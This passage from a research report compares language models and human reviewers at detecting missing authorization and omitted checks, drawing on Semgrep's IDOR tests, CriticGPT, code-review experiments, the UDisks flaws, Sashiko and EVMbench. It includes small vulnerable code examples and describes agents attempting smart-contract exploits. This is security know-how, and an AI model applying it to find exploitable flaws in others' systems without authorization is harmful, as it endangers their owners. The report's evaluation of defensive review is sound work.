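Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), added Codex with GPT-5-Codex, a newer model. Only 2 of Codex's 44 reports of missing authorization were real. Semgrep then grouped the reports by where the application's protection was.

| Location of the protection | Claude Code, real reports | Codex with GPT-5-Codex, real reports |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
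| Same function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 |
| Applied automatically by the framework or similar code | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

(Claude Code's rows add up to 14 real reports, one more than in the company's overall count.)

The table shows that about four fifths of Claude Code's false alarms concerned code whose protection was spread across files or applied automatically. Its figures aren't detection rates. Low figures in the lower rows are nearly guaranteed, because when an application has protection in another file, a report that the protection is missing will usually be false.

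In a typical case, a web page's function fetches a project by its number and returns the details with no visible permission check, but the function it calls to fetch the project refuses anyone who isn't the owner. The agent had the whole repository and could have opened that second function, but according to Semgrep, the agents rarely reasoned beyond one function or file.

Some other false alarms involved data that was meant to be public, such as user profiles. An automatic fix in these cases could break a working feature.

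The agents did best when all the relevant code was close together. Claude Code found a serious weakened condition in a program called Indico, where any user could view anyone else's account information. This simplified version shows the mistake:

```python
def export_user(self, user):
    user = User.get(self._user_id)
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):
        raise HTTPAPIError("You do not have access to that info", 403)
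    return [UserSchema().dump(user)]
```

At first, `user` is the person making the request. The first line of the function reassigns `user` to the owner of the requested account, so the check tests whether the owner may modify their own account and always passes.

Semgrep found that when the protection is in another file, telling a model to look for the application's authorization code can correct some mistakes. This usually takes several prompts, and the model may still make false assumptions.

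### Tests with newer models

It is not yet known whether newer models have closed this gap. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the company's open-source agent as very effective at finding missing authorization, but GitHub is assessing its own tool.

Liu and Böhme's experiment is independent of the companies that sell these tools, and its results with a 2026 model are encouraging. But the researchers gave the model one function at a time and had chosen functions with real flaws. The model never had to search a repository for a check that might make its report false, and Claude Code's errors most often came from that search. A direct comparison would require rerunning Semgrep's searches with a current model on the same 11 applications. Semgrep withheld the applications' names when it published the first study so that their developers could fix the flaws first.

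## Comparisons of people and models on the same code

Unlike the paired tests and codebase searches, three studies compared people and models on the same code, and their results conflict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that models caught many more planted bugs than paid contractors did. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (Begolli, Aksoy and Neider, 2025) found that engineers wrote better review comments than small models did. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), a model reviewed changes that people had already reviewed and repeated only a tenth of their comments.

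The studies differed so much in their people, models and definitions of success that all three results may be right. None of the studies was designed to measure omitted checks.

| | McAleese and colleagues | Begolli and colleagues | Crupi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT and CriticGPT, both from the GPT-4 family | Three small models with further training on C# code | GPT-4 Turbo |
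| People | Contractors who help train ChatGPT | Six professional engineers | Reviewers in popular open-source projects |
| Time per review | About 50 minutes (median) | 5 to 7 minutes | Not recorded |
| Faults | Seeded, plus some natural ones | Natural | Natural, and only those that people had commented on |
| Omitted checks | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | A few missing tests for empty values |

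### OpenAI's CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers during training. If raters overlook a bug, they can end up rewarding faulty code. Newer models have long since replaced both CriticGPT and the ChatGPT of that time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

To get code with known faults, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python answers that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ran a model critic on the altered code to confirm that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule. Other contractors and the models then reviewed the altered code.

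These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. Most of the programs were short, so 50 minutes should have been enough to read them closely.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the catch rates only in a chart, but it gives a figure for one difficult subset. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect altered programs. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic models still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs.

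The rule for choosing bugs favoured ones that a model sometimes missed, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. But CriticGPT also had an advantage, because most of its training data contained bugs inserted in the same way. Ordinary ChatGPT didn't have that training and still beat the contractors, so the training can't fully explain the models' lead.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' poor results, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library or subject, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers also caution that the contractors don't represent the best possible human performance, and that "it is surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models".

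McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. Some of the models' lead over human reviewers may therefore come from making more claims rather than from understanding the code better.

The models' lead was smaller in a second test on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the models' critiques of inserted bugs. A contractor had already caught every bug in the second test, so it left out the bugs that people tend to miss. The raters' preferences also don't measure how many bugs the models or people caught.

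#### Two examples that involve checks

McAleese and colleagues didn't sort the inserted bugs by type, so the study has no catch rate for omitted checks. Two of the paper's illustrations, which aren't part of the test results, do involve checks. In one, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only from a folder called `/safedir`. This is a simplified version of its test:

```python
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
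    raise FileAccessError("access denied")
```

A file in a folder called `/safedir_private` also passes because its path begins with the same characters. CriticGPT flagged this weakened condition and suggested a safer comparison.

The other illustration is a program that encrypts messages. The encryption step produces a tag for detecting whether anyone has altered the message, but the program discards the tag and never checks it. CriticGPT reported this omitted check. According to the paper, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on the same program describes a problem that doesn't exist.

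CriticGPT had to attach every comment to a passage quoted from the code. The model can quote an inserted flaw directly, but for an omitted check it has to quote a related line, such as the one that discards the tag. This format may make omissions harder to report, though the study didn't test that.

#### Invented problems and mixed teams

The models reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than the contractors did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but the paper still calls the rate "quite high".

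OpenAI could adjust how cautious CriticGPT was. For each program, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

score = predicted rating + *w* × number of quoted passages

A model trained on contractors' judgements predicted the rating, and *w* set the reward for a longer critique. Raising *w* made CriticGPT catch more bugs but also report more problems that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

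Contractors also reviewed code with CriticGPT's help. Each contractor received a review form containing CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them or add others. These teams wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone, but they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT.

The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. They seem to have mostly filtered out false reports rather than searched the code again. If so, a team of this kind would have little advantage over the model alone in catching an omitted check that the model had missed.

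In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct, without running the code. The wrong solutions contained ChatGPT's own errors rather than inserted bugs. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve the contractors' choices.

### Human comments as the answer key

Crupi and colleagues used changes from working projects, which are more realistic than altered snippets. From 179 pull requests, they collected 447 comments in which people had asked for an improvement to a Java or Python program. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo each file that people had commented on, along with its diff, and asked it to list any issues.

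GPT-4 Turbo made the same recommendation as the human reviewer for 45 of the 447 comments (10%). The count rises to 103 (23%) if it includes cases where the model raised the same issue but was vague or proposed another solution.

Most of the human comments had little to do with safety. The study classes 266 of them as requests for refactoring, which means improving the code without changing what it does. One reviewer, for example, asked for `TIME` to be replaced with `DURATION` in a constant's name. A model that doesn't flag the name hasn't missed a fault that could harm anyone.

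Among the comments about bugs, which are more relevant, GPT-4 Turbo matched a few requests from human reviewers to add a missing check for an empty value. In the Apollo project, a function returned an empty result when its search failed, and both the human reviewer and the model warned that the code didn't handle this case.

The model tested by Crupi and colleagues missed every incorrect `if` condition that people had reported. It still answered "ok" every time when a prompt told it what kind of problem to look for. BugStone's rules helped models far more, perhaps because each rule named a particular function and the missing step. Some of the incorrect conditions in the Crupi study may have been too strict rather than too weak, so the result isn't about weakened conditions alone.

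GPT-4 Turbo performed worse when given more context. In a second run on 155 of the pull requests, the researchers added the change description, all the changed files, and as many of the files they import as would fit. The share of human comments the model matched fell to 4%. It approved 56% of the pull requests without raising any issue, up from 4% in the first run.

This is a bad sign for catching omitted checks, since the evidence that a check is missing is often in another file. An agent that opens only the files it needs might do better than a model that receives everything at once, but the study didn't test such an agent.

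#### What the model found and people did not

This study uses human comments as the answer key, so the people have perfect recall by definition and the model can at best equal them. If the model's comments were the key, the people would look just as bad, because only 101 of GPT-4 Turbo's 1,290 comments (8%) even partly matched a human comment.

The researchers judged a random sample of 292 of the comments that matched nothing:

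- 115 were meaningful.
- 68 were not meaningful.
- 86 were generic, such as a request to double-check the change.
- The researchers didn't know the projects well enough to judge the other 23.

At that rate, the model made roughly 470 meaningful comments that no person had made, about as many as the 447 human comments. "Meaningful" is a modest standard, and the human reviewers may have noticed some of these points but not thought them worth raising. Still, the 10% figure doesn't show that people found ten times as many problems as the model.

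One of the model's extra comments identified a real bug that the reviewers had missed, even though it was visible in the code. The new code was meant to shorten either of two pieces of text if it exceeded 16,000 characters. After measuring the second, it stored the shortened version under the name of the first.

Another extra comment from the model was a warning to make sure the program checks whether a user is authorized to create apps. The warning is useful only if no other file makes that check. The paper includes the comment only as an example of a security issue and doesn't evaluate it.

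An answer key made from human reviewers' comments is especially unsuitable for omitted checks, because people often overlook them. If every reviewer overlooks an omission, the key leaves it out, and a model that finds it gets no credit. Deliberately adding known defects to the code avoids this problem.

#### A small study of C# code

Begolli and colleagues used 40 pull requests, each with one block of changed code, from Lovion, a company that makes software for managing infrastructure networks. Two senior engineers decided that 20 of the changes needed a review comment.

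The first task was to say whether each change needed a comment. CodeReviewer, a model built for code review and further trained on C#, did about as well as the majority vote of six engineers. So did SonarQube, a rule-based scanner with no language model. Doing well on this task therefore doesn't require much understanding of what the code is for.

The engineers did better than every model at writing comments, with higher ratings for both information and relevance. The best of the models with further training, CodeLlama-7B, averaged 3.80 out of 5 for information and 3.67 for relevance. Most of the models took less than a minute per change.

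The comparison favours people in two ways. The engineers who wrote the human comments also rated the models' comments, and two engineers decided which changes needed a comment. If both overlooked an omitted check, the change would count as sound.

The models were also small. The two larger ones had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't afford to test GPT-4o. Model size can matter a great deal for this kind of work, as it did in Li and colleagues' paired test. The C# study is therefore evidence that engineers beat small models in 2025, but it provides little evidence about how they compared with the strongest models of that year.

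GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model, but it was already old when Crupi and colleagues published their results in 2026. In both studies, old or small models and a human answer key biased the result towards people. OpenAI's study was biased towards models, because its contractors were reading unfamiliar code with faults known in advance. None of the three studies compared a current model with people who knew the code well, using faults that neither side had defined.

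### Starting from a model's review

People often read a model's review before or during their own. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects what people find. They compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed six small programs, each available in Java and Python.

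The researchers had put 48 issues into the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors in logic. There were three conditions:

- Some reviewers started with only the code.
- Some also received a review written by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4.
- Others received a review that listed every seeded issue. The researchers had written it themselves, but they had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the reviewers that it was automatic.

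Developers in the last two conditions could keep, change or delete the comments they received and add their own.

| | Code only | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reviews | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Seeded issues in the supplied review | none supplied | 42% on average | 100% |
| Seeded issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
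| Different lines that the whole group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

ChatGPT's review led people to report more issues but not more of the seeded ones. The additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the seeded issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's other findings an average of 1.6. The developers in the experiment kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised.

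ChatGPT's review didn't save time either. Reviewers who were given a review took longer on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They had to read each comment and check it against the code, which takes time even when every comment is correct.

#### Issues that ChatGPT had missed

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the seeded issues on average. Unaided reviewers found about half of all the seeded issues. If people who started from ChatGPT's review had found half of the remaining 58%, they would have ended with about 71%:

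42% + 0.5 × 58% = 71%

Their median was 50%, so they seem to have found few of the issues that ChatGPT had missed. The expected figure of 71% is rough, because it mixes averages with medians and assumes that the issues ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others. It would be lower if people and ChatGPT tend to find the same easy issues.

The lines that people commented on support the view that ChatGPT's review narrowed their search. Individual reviews covered similar numbers of lines in all three conditions, but reviewers who had only the code commented on more varied lines, while those given a review tended to stay with the lines it flagged. This matters most when several people review the same change, because part of the benefit of a second reviewer is that they may look somewhere else.

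This could make people more likely to miss an omitted check than an inserted flaw when the model flagged neither. Suppose a model reviews the version of `transfer` without an ownership test, and flags only an unclear name and a missing comment. A person who checks those two points has to read some of the function and could come across an inserted flaw, such as a line that logs a session key, but no line would draw their attention to the missing ownership test.

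A reviewer who spends the available time checking a model's list may also never ask the routine questions that helped some people find the missing bound in the vacation program. Tufano and colleagues didn't test this directly. One class of issue they seeded was faulty checks, but they don't report how often people found those in each condition.

Incomplete model reviews appear to be common. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% reported that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. Also, 32% reported incorrect comments caused by missing project knowledge, and 28% reported incorrect comments caused by relevant code or documentation being outside the pull request. Reviewers often need both project knowledge and this outside material to recognize missing authorization.

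Existing comments can also widen a reviewer's search. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, and some of them could see existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A model that flags one missing ownership check might therefore prompt the reviewer to look for others.

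Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the model's review only after they have submitted their own. People would then search the code independently, and the model could still add to what they found. This wouldn't save any time, and the experiment didn't test it.

With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. The paper's estimate and standard error are consistent with ChatGPT's review having any effect from halving to doubling the odds that a person reported a seeded issue. Tufano and colleagues call for replications for this reason. In a similar pattern, OpenAI's contractors deleted a model's comments more readily than they added their own, but they were doing a different task.

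### The claim that agents supersede human review

In June 2026, Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argued that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. He makes three main claims:

- Agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people.
- Having people review code that agents write provides no real assurance, because the reviewers tend to approve whatever looks plausible. It also creates a queue, because agents produce code faster than people can read it.
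- The few defects that only a person would catch are no longer worth the hours and delays of human review.

The paper argues from existing evidence and reports no new experiment. Much of its case rests on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair reported problems in Python projects. An early system based on GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. This is rapid progress, but each task starts with a description of what is wrong, whereas a reviewer looking for an omitted check has to work out that something is wrong.

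For review itself, Monperrus relies on older evidence. He cites a 2022 paper on CodeReviewer for the claim that its comments are at least comparable to those of trained people in a significant fraction of cases. When Begolli and colleagues trained CodeReviewer further and tested it, their engineers still wrote better comments. Semgrep got different findings from identical runs of Claude Code, although Monperrus says that agents' reviews are deterministic.

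*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments dealt with defects or improvements to the code, while people also discussed testing, explained things and passed on knowledge. This reflects how projects use agents now, and agents might be able to do more. People also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing code written by AI than code written by people. This suggests that they weren't approving AI code automatically, although the code could also have had more problems.

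Other evidence favours Monperrus. Unaided people are poor at noticing a missing bound, and OpenAI's contractors did worse than models in 2024. None of the comparisons in which people did better used a model released in 2026, and the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, in Liu and Böhme's test suggest that models have improved. A current agent may well find more omitted checks than a typical reviewer, but the existing comparisons with people are too old to show whether it does.

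#### Shared blind spots

Monperrus concedes that a model may miss the same kinds of vulnerability that it tends to write. *Broken by Default* (2026) provides some evidence on this. Each model reviewed the programs it had written, 89 in total across the models, all of which a mathematical proof tool had shown to be vulnerable. The models identified 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable.

Models therefore often catch faults in review that they failed to avoid when writing the code. But every program in the experiment was vulnerable, so the 79% doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code. And because each model reviewed only its own code, the result doesn't show whether another model would have caught the 19 programs they missed.

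To guard against misses, Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change, and approving it only if they all agree. He also proposes using specialized models for security. The benefit depends on how independent their mistakes are. For two reviewers, A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose three agents each miss 40% of omitted checks. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same check only 6.4% of the time. If they always miss the same checks, all three miss 40%, and the extra agents catch nothing more. Requiring all three to approve a change also increases false alarms. If each agent wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, independently of the others, at least one will object to about 27% of sound changes.

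Reviewers can share a blind spot because they had similar training or because they lack the same information. Using a different model for the review may help with the first cause. But if the project's files don't say who may move money from an account, the agent writing the code may leave out the ownership check, and a reviewing agent with the same files has no better reason to expect one, even if it uses a different model. A colleague who knows the rule might notice the omission, though people can share blind spots too.

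Monperrus leaves some decisions to people, including those about high-risk changes, code under legal regulation, and "changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". Many cases of missing authorization fit the last description, so his proposal would keep human review for some of the faults most relevant to this report.

Those changes are hard to recognize. In his proposal, people step in when an agent reports that it is uncertain or when a change crosses a risk threshold. An agent with no information about an unwritten rule has no basis for reporting uncertainty about breaking it. A threshold could work better if the project bases it on what the code does, for example by sending every change that involves accounts or permissions to a person, but that person would still have to notice the missing check.

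## Records from working projects

Two senior developers reviewed a change to UDisks, a Linux program that manages disks, and neither noticed that two of its functions lacked a permission check. The project later used Claude Opus 4.6 to review the code. The model missed both flaws in two reviews and found them in a third.

Records from working projects involve real code and the people who maintain it. But a flaw usually enters these records because people either missed it or found it, and both kinds of selection distort the comparison between people and models.

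### Two unprotected functions in UDisks

UDisks runs with full control of the machine and carries out disk operations for users who don't have that control. Before a sensitive operation, it should check the user's permission through Polkit, a Linux service that controls which users may do what. The two functions, which save and restore the header of an encrypted disk, omitted this check. The header holds the disk's keys in protected form, so a user who can overwrite it without permission can make the whole disk unreadable.

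The project's developers learned of the two flaws, now listed as CVE-2026-26103 and CVE-2026-26104, in February 2026. They were already using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in their older code, so they tested whether it would have caught these two.

They first made two general requests for a code review, and neither review mentioned the missing checks. For the third review, they started a new session and asked the model to concentrate on security. The tool divided the work among several agents, and the one examining privileges and authorization reported both functions and rated the problem critical. As evidence, it listed five other places in the same file where the program checks authorization, and noted that the project's Polkit policy had no entry for either operation.

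Crix automatically makes this kind of comparison with similar code, but the model also used the Polkit policy file, which isn't part of the C code. The report is also too specific to be a complaint about something else that happened to match.

#### How much the third review proves

Because the developers knew the answer before they began, they knew that something concerning security was still missing after two reviews. A team without that knowledge might have stopped after the second review, or overlooked the important finding in a long list. The developers don't say how many false alarms came with the correct report.

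The third review might have succeeded with the old prompt too, since the new prompt was tried only once and Semgrep got very different findings from identical runs. The change of prompt could still have helped, as asking for a security review helped people a great deal in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

The wording of the request did affect other reviews of the same project. When the developers asked only for a code review, they mostly got a general description of the project. In one, the model rated the security of UDisks as excellent and reported no critical issues. When they asked the model to report any issues or bugs it found, it listed 16, three of them high priority. It also left out the project's tests unless they asked for those by name.

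One review was rarely enough even for ordinary bugs. The model seemed to stop after a certain number of issues, and running it again after the fixes turned up more. The runs produced 235 issues across about 100,000 lines of C in UDisks and a related library, libblockdev. The largest group, 41, concerned memory and other resources that the code failed to release properly, and another 27 were mistakes in spelling, grammar or documentation. By the last runs, false alarms and trivial complaints seemed to outnumber new bugs. That is a natural place to stop, but bugs that this kind of prompt doesn't reveal may remain.

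The human reviewers also worked from a proposed change, while the model searched the finished program and could open any file. The people could have opened the same files, but nothing in the change would have prompted them to. The case shows that a 2026 model can find missing authorization that two people who knew the project had overlooked, but it doesn't show how often models or human reviewers catch such omissions.

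### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

The numbers from the Linux kernel are much larger. On 17 March 2026, Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced a review system called Sashiko. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others (Gushchin, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the software.

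The project's own description, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, lists eleven stages. Seven of them examine the patch from different angles:

1. The purpose of the change and any flaws in its design.
2. Whether the code does what its author claims, including whether any pieces are missing.
3. The order in which the code runs, including missing tests of return values and limits that are off by one.
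4. Memory and other resources.
5. Locking, which stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once.
6. Security, such as reads and writes outside a buffer.
7. The handling of hardware.

The other four stages merge duplicate concerns, drop those the code contradicts, check and grade the rest, and write a reply to the patch's author.

Several of these stages target omitted checks. Stage 3 covers unchecked return values, and stage 6 covers unsafe buffer accesses, which often result from a missing bound. The summary of the security stage doesn't mention permission checks. The false alarms that CREED and Claude Code produced often came from overlooking a safeguard elsewhere in the program, and the later stages could help with these. But those stages could also discard a correct report if the model wrongly concludes that another function makes the check.

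#### The 53.6% figure

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the earlier change responsible. A tester can then check whether a reviewer would have caught the bug in that earlier change. Sashiko's developers took the last 1,000 fixes with such a line, without filtering them, and report that Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs.

The figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributes the increase to better models, changes to the review stages and better instructions for particular parts of the kernel. He argues that 100% is probably out of reach because some of the bugs, such as performance problems and obscure build failures, are very hard or impossible to see by reading code.

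The people who built Sashiko also measured its performance. Searches in October 2026 did not find how they decided that a comment matched a bug, or how many of the 1,000 bugs were omitted checks. Both details matter a great deal for interpreting the result. The matching rule can greatly change the number of detections. In Li and colleagues' paired test, requiring the right cause removed about two thirds of one model's detections.

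Sashiko found 536 of the 1,000 bugs, but that overall rate alone implies almost nothing about omitted checks. If 100 of the bugs were omitted checks, Sashiko could have found all of them or none, because it missed 464 bugs in total. It would be certain to have found at least one only if the set contained more than 464 omitted checks.

#### False alarms and the maintainers

The Linux Foundation puts false alarms "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of those as debatable. It doesn't say what the 20% is a share of. If it means that fewer than 20% of Sashiko's comments are wrong, precision is above 80%. If it means that Sashiko wrongly objects to up to 20% of sound patches, precision could be much lower. With a bug in one patch in ten and a recall of 53.6%, the formula for precision gives

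0.1 × 0.536 ÷ (0.1 × 0.536 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 23%

Gushchin says Sashiko's reviews are rarely completely wrong but sometimes include minor complaints. He asks for better tests of false alarms and suggests using a set of commits that experts have confirmed to be faultless.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, summarizes a dispute among maintainers over the same ambiguity. Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a required part of reviewing the kernel's memory-management code, and cited a rate of about 60% for finding actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that the 60% was a share of reviews rather than of individual comments, so maintainers would have to read more wrong comments than they might expect from that figure. He and others considered the tool too noisy for people who were already overworked.

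Stoakes's point can make a large difference. The blog post covers 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. At that rate, 100 reviews would contain about 230 findings. If 60 of those reviews each had exactly one correct finding and the rest had none, only 26% of the findings would be correct. The true share could be higher, since some reviews may have more than one correct finding.

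The post's own analysis concerns what the comments are about. The author used scripts that search for phrases, so the shares are approximate:

| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 |
| Bugs that were there before the patch | 9% | 62 |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 |

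"Missing check" was one of the phrases that placed a finding in the top row, but the post doesn't count those findings separately. The reviews are public, so someone else could count them. The findings about interactions may matter most for omitted checks, because whether a check is needed often depends on what a function's callers do. The author thinks findings about interactions are the hardest for a human reviewer to produce.

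Older bugs are a small share of the findings. They appeared in only 19% of reviews, but took up more than a quarter of the text in those reviews on average. Someone who makes a small repair to a function may therefore receive a report about a check that another person left out years ago, and feel obliged to deal with it. The scripts detected almost no complaints repeated across reviews, so repetition doesn't explain the maintainers' frustration.

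The arguments continued in May. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026), kernel developer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected to recording Sashiko's analysis in the kernel's permanent history, where he thought it would be useless a year later. He also called the tool closed-source. Gushchin answered that Sashiko is open, though the model behind the public service is not.

### Bugs that people had already missed

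The Linux Foundation suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" already better than people, because all of the bugs in its test had passed human review. This comparison is unfair because human reviewers score zero on this set however good they are. A bug that a reviewer catches never enters the kernel, so nobody has to repair it later and it can't appear among the 1,000 bugs in the test.

Suppose human reviewers check changes that contain 100 bugs, catching 60 and missing 40. Somebody later runs a model on the 40 they missed, and it finds 21, or about 53%.

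| | Bugs people caught | Bugs people missed | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| People found | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The model found | unknown | 21 | 21 to 81 |

The model's total could be anywhere from 21, if it would have caught none of the 60 bugs that people caught, to 81, if it would have caught all of them. At 81 it would be much better than people, and it would equal them if it caught 39 of their 60, or 65%. A test like Sashiko's doesn't measure how many of those 60 the model would catch.

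The bugs that people catch may well be easier. If so, a model that finds half of the hard ones should find more than half of the easy ones. But the bugs that are easy for people could be different from those that are easy for models. For example, a maintainer might notice a bug at once because of a conversation that isn't reflected in the code, while Sashiko misses it.

There is one situation in which the unknown number doesn't matter. Let *h* be the share of bugs that people catch and *m* the share of the rest that the model finds. Even if it finds none of the bugs that people catch, the model finds more than they do when

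*m*(1 − *h*) > *h*

With *m* at 53.6%, this holds if people catch fewer than about 35% of the bugs. In the vacation experiment, only 21% of people found the missing bound in their first review. If kernel reviewers also caught 21% of omitted checks, and Sashiko found 53.6% of the ones they missed, Sashiko would find at least 42% of all omitted checks, twice the human rate. No direct evidence supports either assumption. Kernel reviewers often know the code well, and Sashiko's rate for omitted checks could be far from its average.

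The set gives better evidence of what happens when a project adds a model to its existing review. In the example, people and the model together catch 81 bugs instead of 60, whatever the unknown number is. This assumes that people keep reviewing as carefully as before. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because people who started from ChatGPT's review seemed to find few of the issues it had missed.

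Bugs that nobody has noticed are also absent from the 1,000. A bug that crashes many people's machines soon gets a repair and a "Fixes:" line, but a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years, so recent repairs may include too few omitted checks.

### Bugs that people had already found

EVMbench, which tests AI agents on smart contracts, has the opposite bias. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, where it can hold and transfer money automatically. An attacker who finds a flaw can often take the money immediately, and nobody can reverse the transfer.

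OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench, a benchmark of code vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), most of the vulnerabilities come from public competitions in which independent auditors search a project's code for flaws. In the detection part, an agent audits the code and is scored on the share of the auditors' findings that it reports. OpenAI counts 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, while other descriptions give 120.

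The auditors score 100% by definition because EVMbench contains only flaws they found. If an agent reports anything else, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is a false alarm or a real flaw that the auditors missed, so the agent gets no credit. The human comments in Crupi and colleagues' study gave people the same advantage. In the example with 100 bugs, EVMbench would contain only the 60 that people caught. A model that found 27 of those would score 45%, and the 21 it found among the other 40 wouldn't count.

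The 100% is also the combined score of all the auditors. The answer key includes every flaw that anyone in the competition found, so a single run of an agent is compared with the combined findings of many people. It is possible that no individual auditor came close to 100%.

#### Detection rates in early 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rate in the original EVMBench test, 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test between 28 February and 8 March 2026 with 26 combinations of models, settings and agent software. Opus 4.6 again detected the most, 57 of 120 vulnerabilities (47.5%).

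The models' training data may have included descriptions of many of these vulnerabilities, since about 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025. Peng and colleagues therefore added 22 attacks on working contracts, all from after mid-February 2026. Each attack exploited one flaw, which the agents had to find in the code. The table shows the models that were run on both tests with the same settings. Some totals exclude recent attacks for which the run or its grading failed.

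| Model | Flaws that auditors found | Flaws behind recent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 of 120 (48%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high reasoning | 27 of 120 (23%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 of 120 (29%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GLM-5 | 25 of 120 (21%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 45 of 120 (38%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The recent attacks are more like Sashiko's bugs, because the contracts' owners had not fixed the flaws in time. Four of the five models did better on the attacks than on the auditors' findings. This does not show that models are especially good at finding what people miss. Attackers had found every one of these flaws, so all of them were possible to find, and some of the contracts may never have had a careful review. Each attack also involved a single flaw, which suits agents that stop after one finding, as OpenAI reports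 they sometimes do. There were also only 20 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from about 43% to 82%.

None of these scores count false alarms, so an agent can report every suspicion without lowering its score. Peng and colleagues say this about both their own test and the original. A working attack would confirm a report, but no agent managed a profitable one in 110 attempts on the recent incidents.

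The answer key also has errors. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) examined EVMbench and judged that at least four vulnerabilities rated as high severity can't be exploited in practice. Removing four would raise Opus 4.6's score to 49% at most, so these errors explain little of its shortfall. OpenZeppelin sells smart contract audits, and Peng did his work as an intern at BlockSec, another security company. Both companies would lose business if agents could replace auditors, but Opus 4.6's results in the original test and the rerun agree closely.

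#### Missing checks in smart contracts

Neither test has a separate detection rate for missing authorization, but individual cases vary enormously. Peng and colleagues name missing access controls among the familiar patterns in the easiest tasks. All 26 configurations succeeded on one of those tasks, and the average score on two others was 88%. Three other cases, one easy and two hard, also involve a check that was absent or too weak:

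| Flaw | Kind | Configurations that found it |
|---|---|---|
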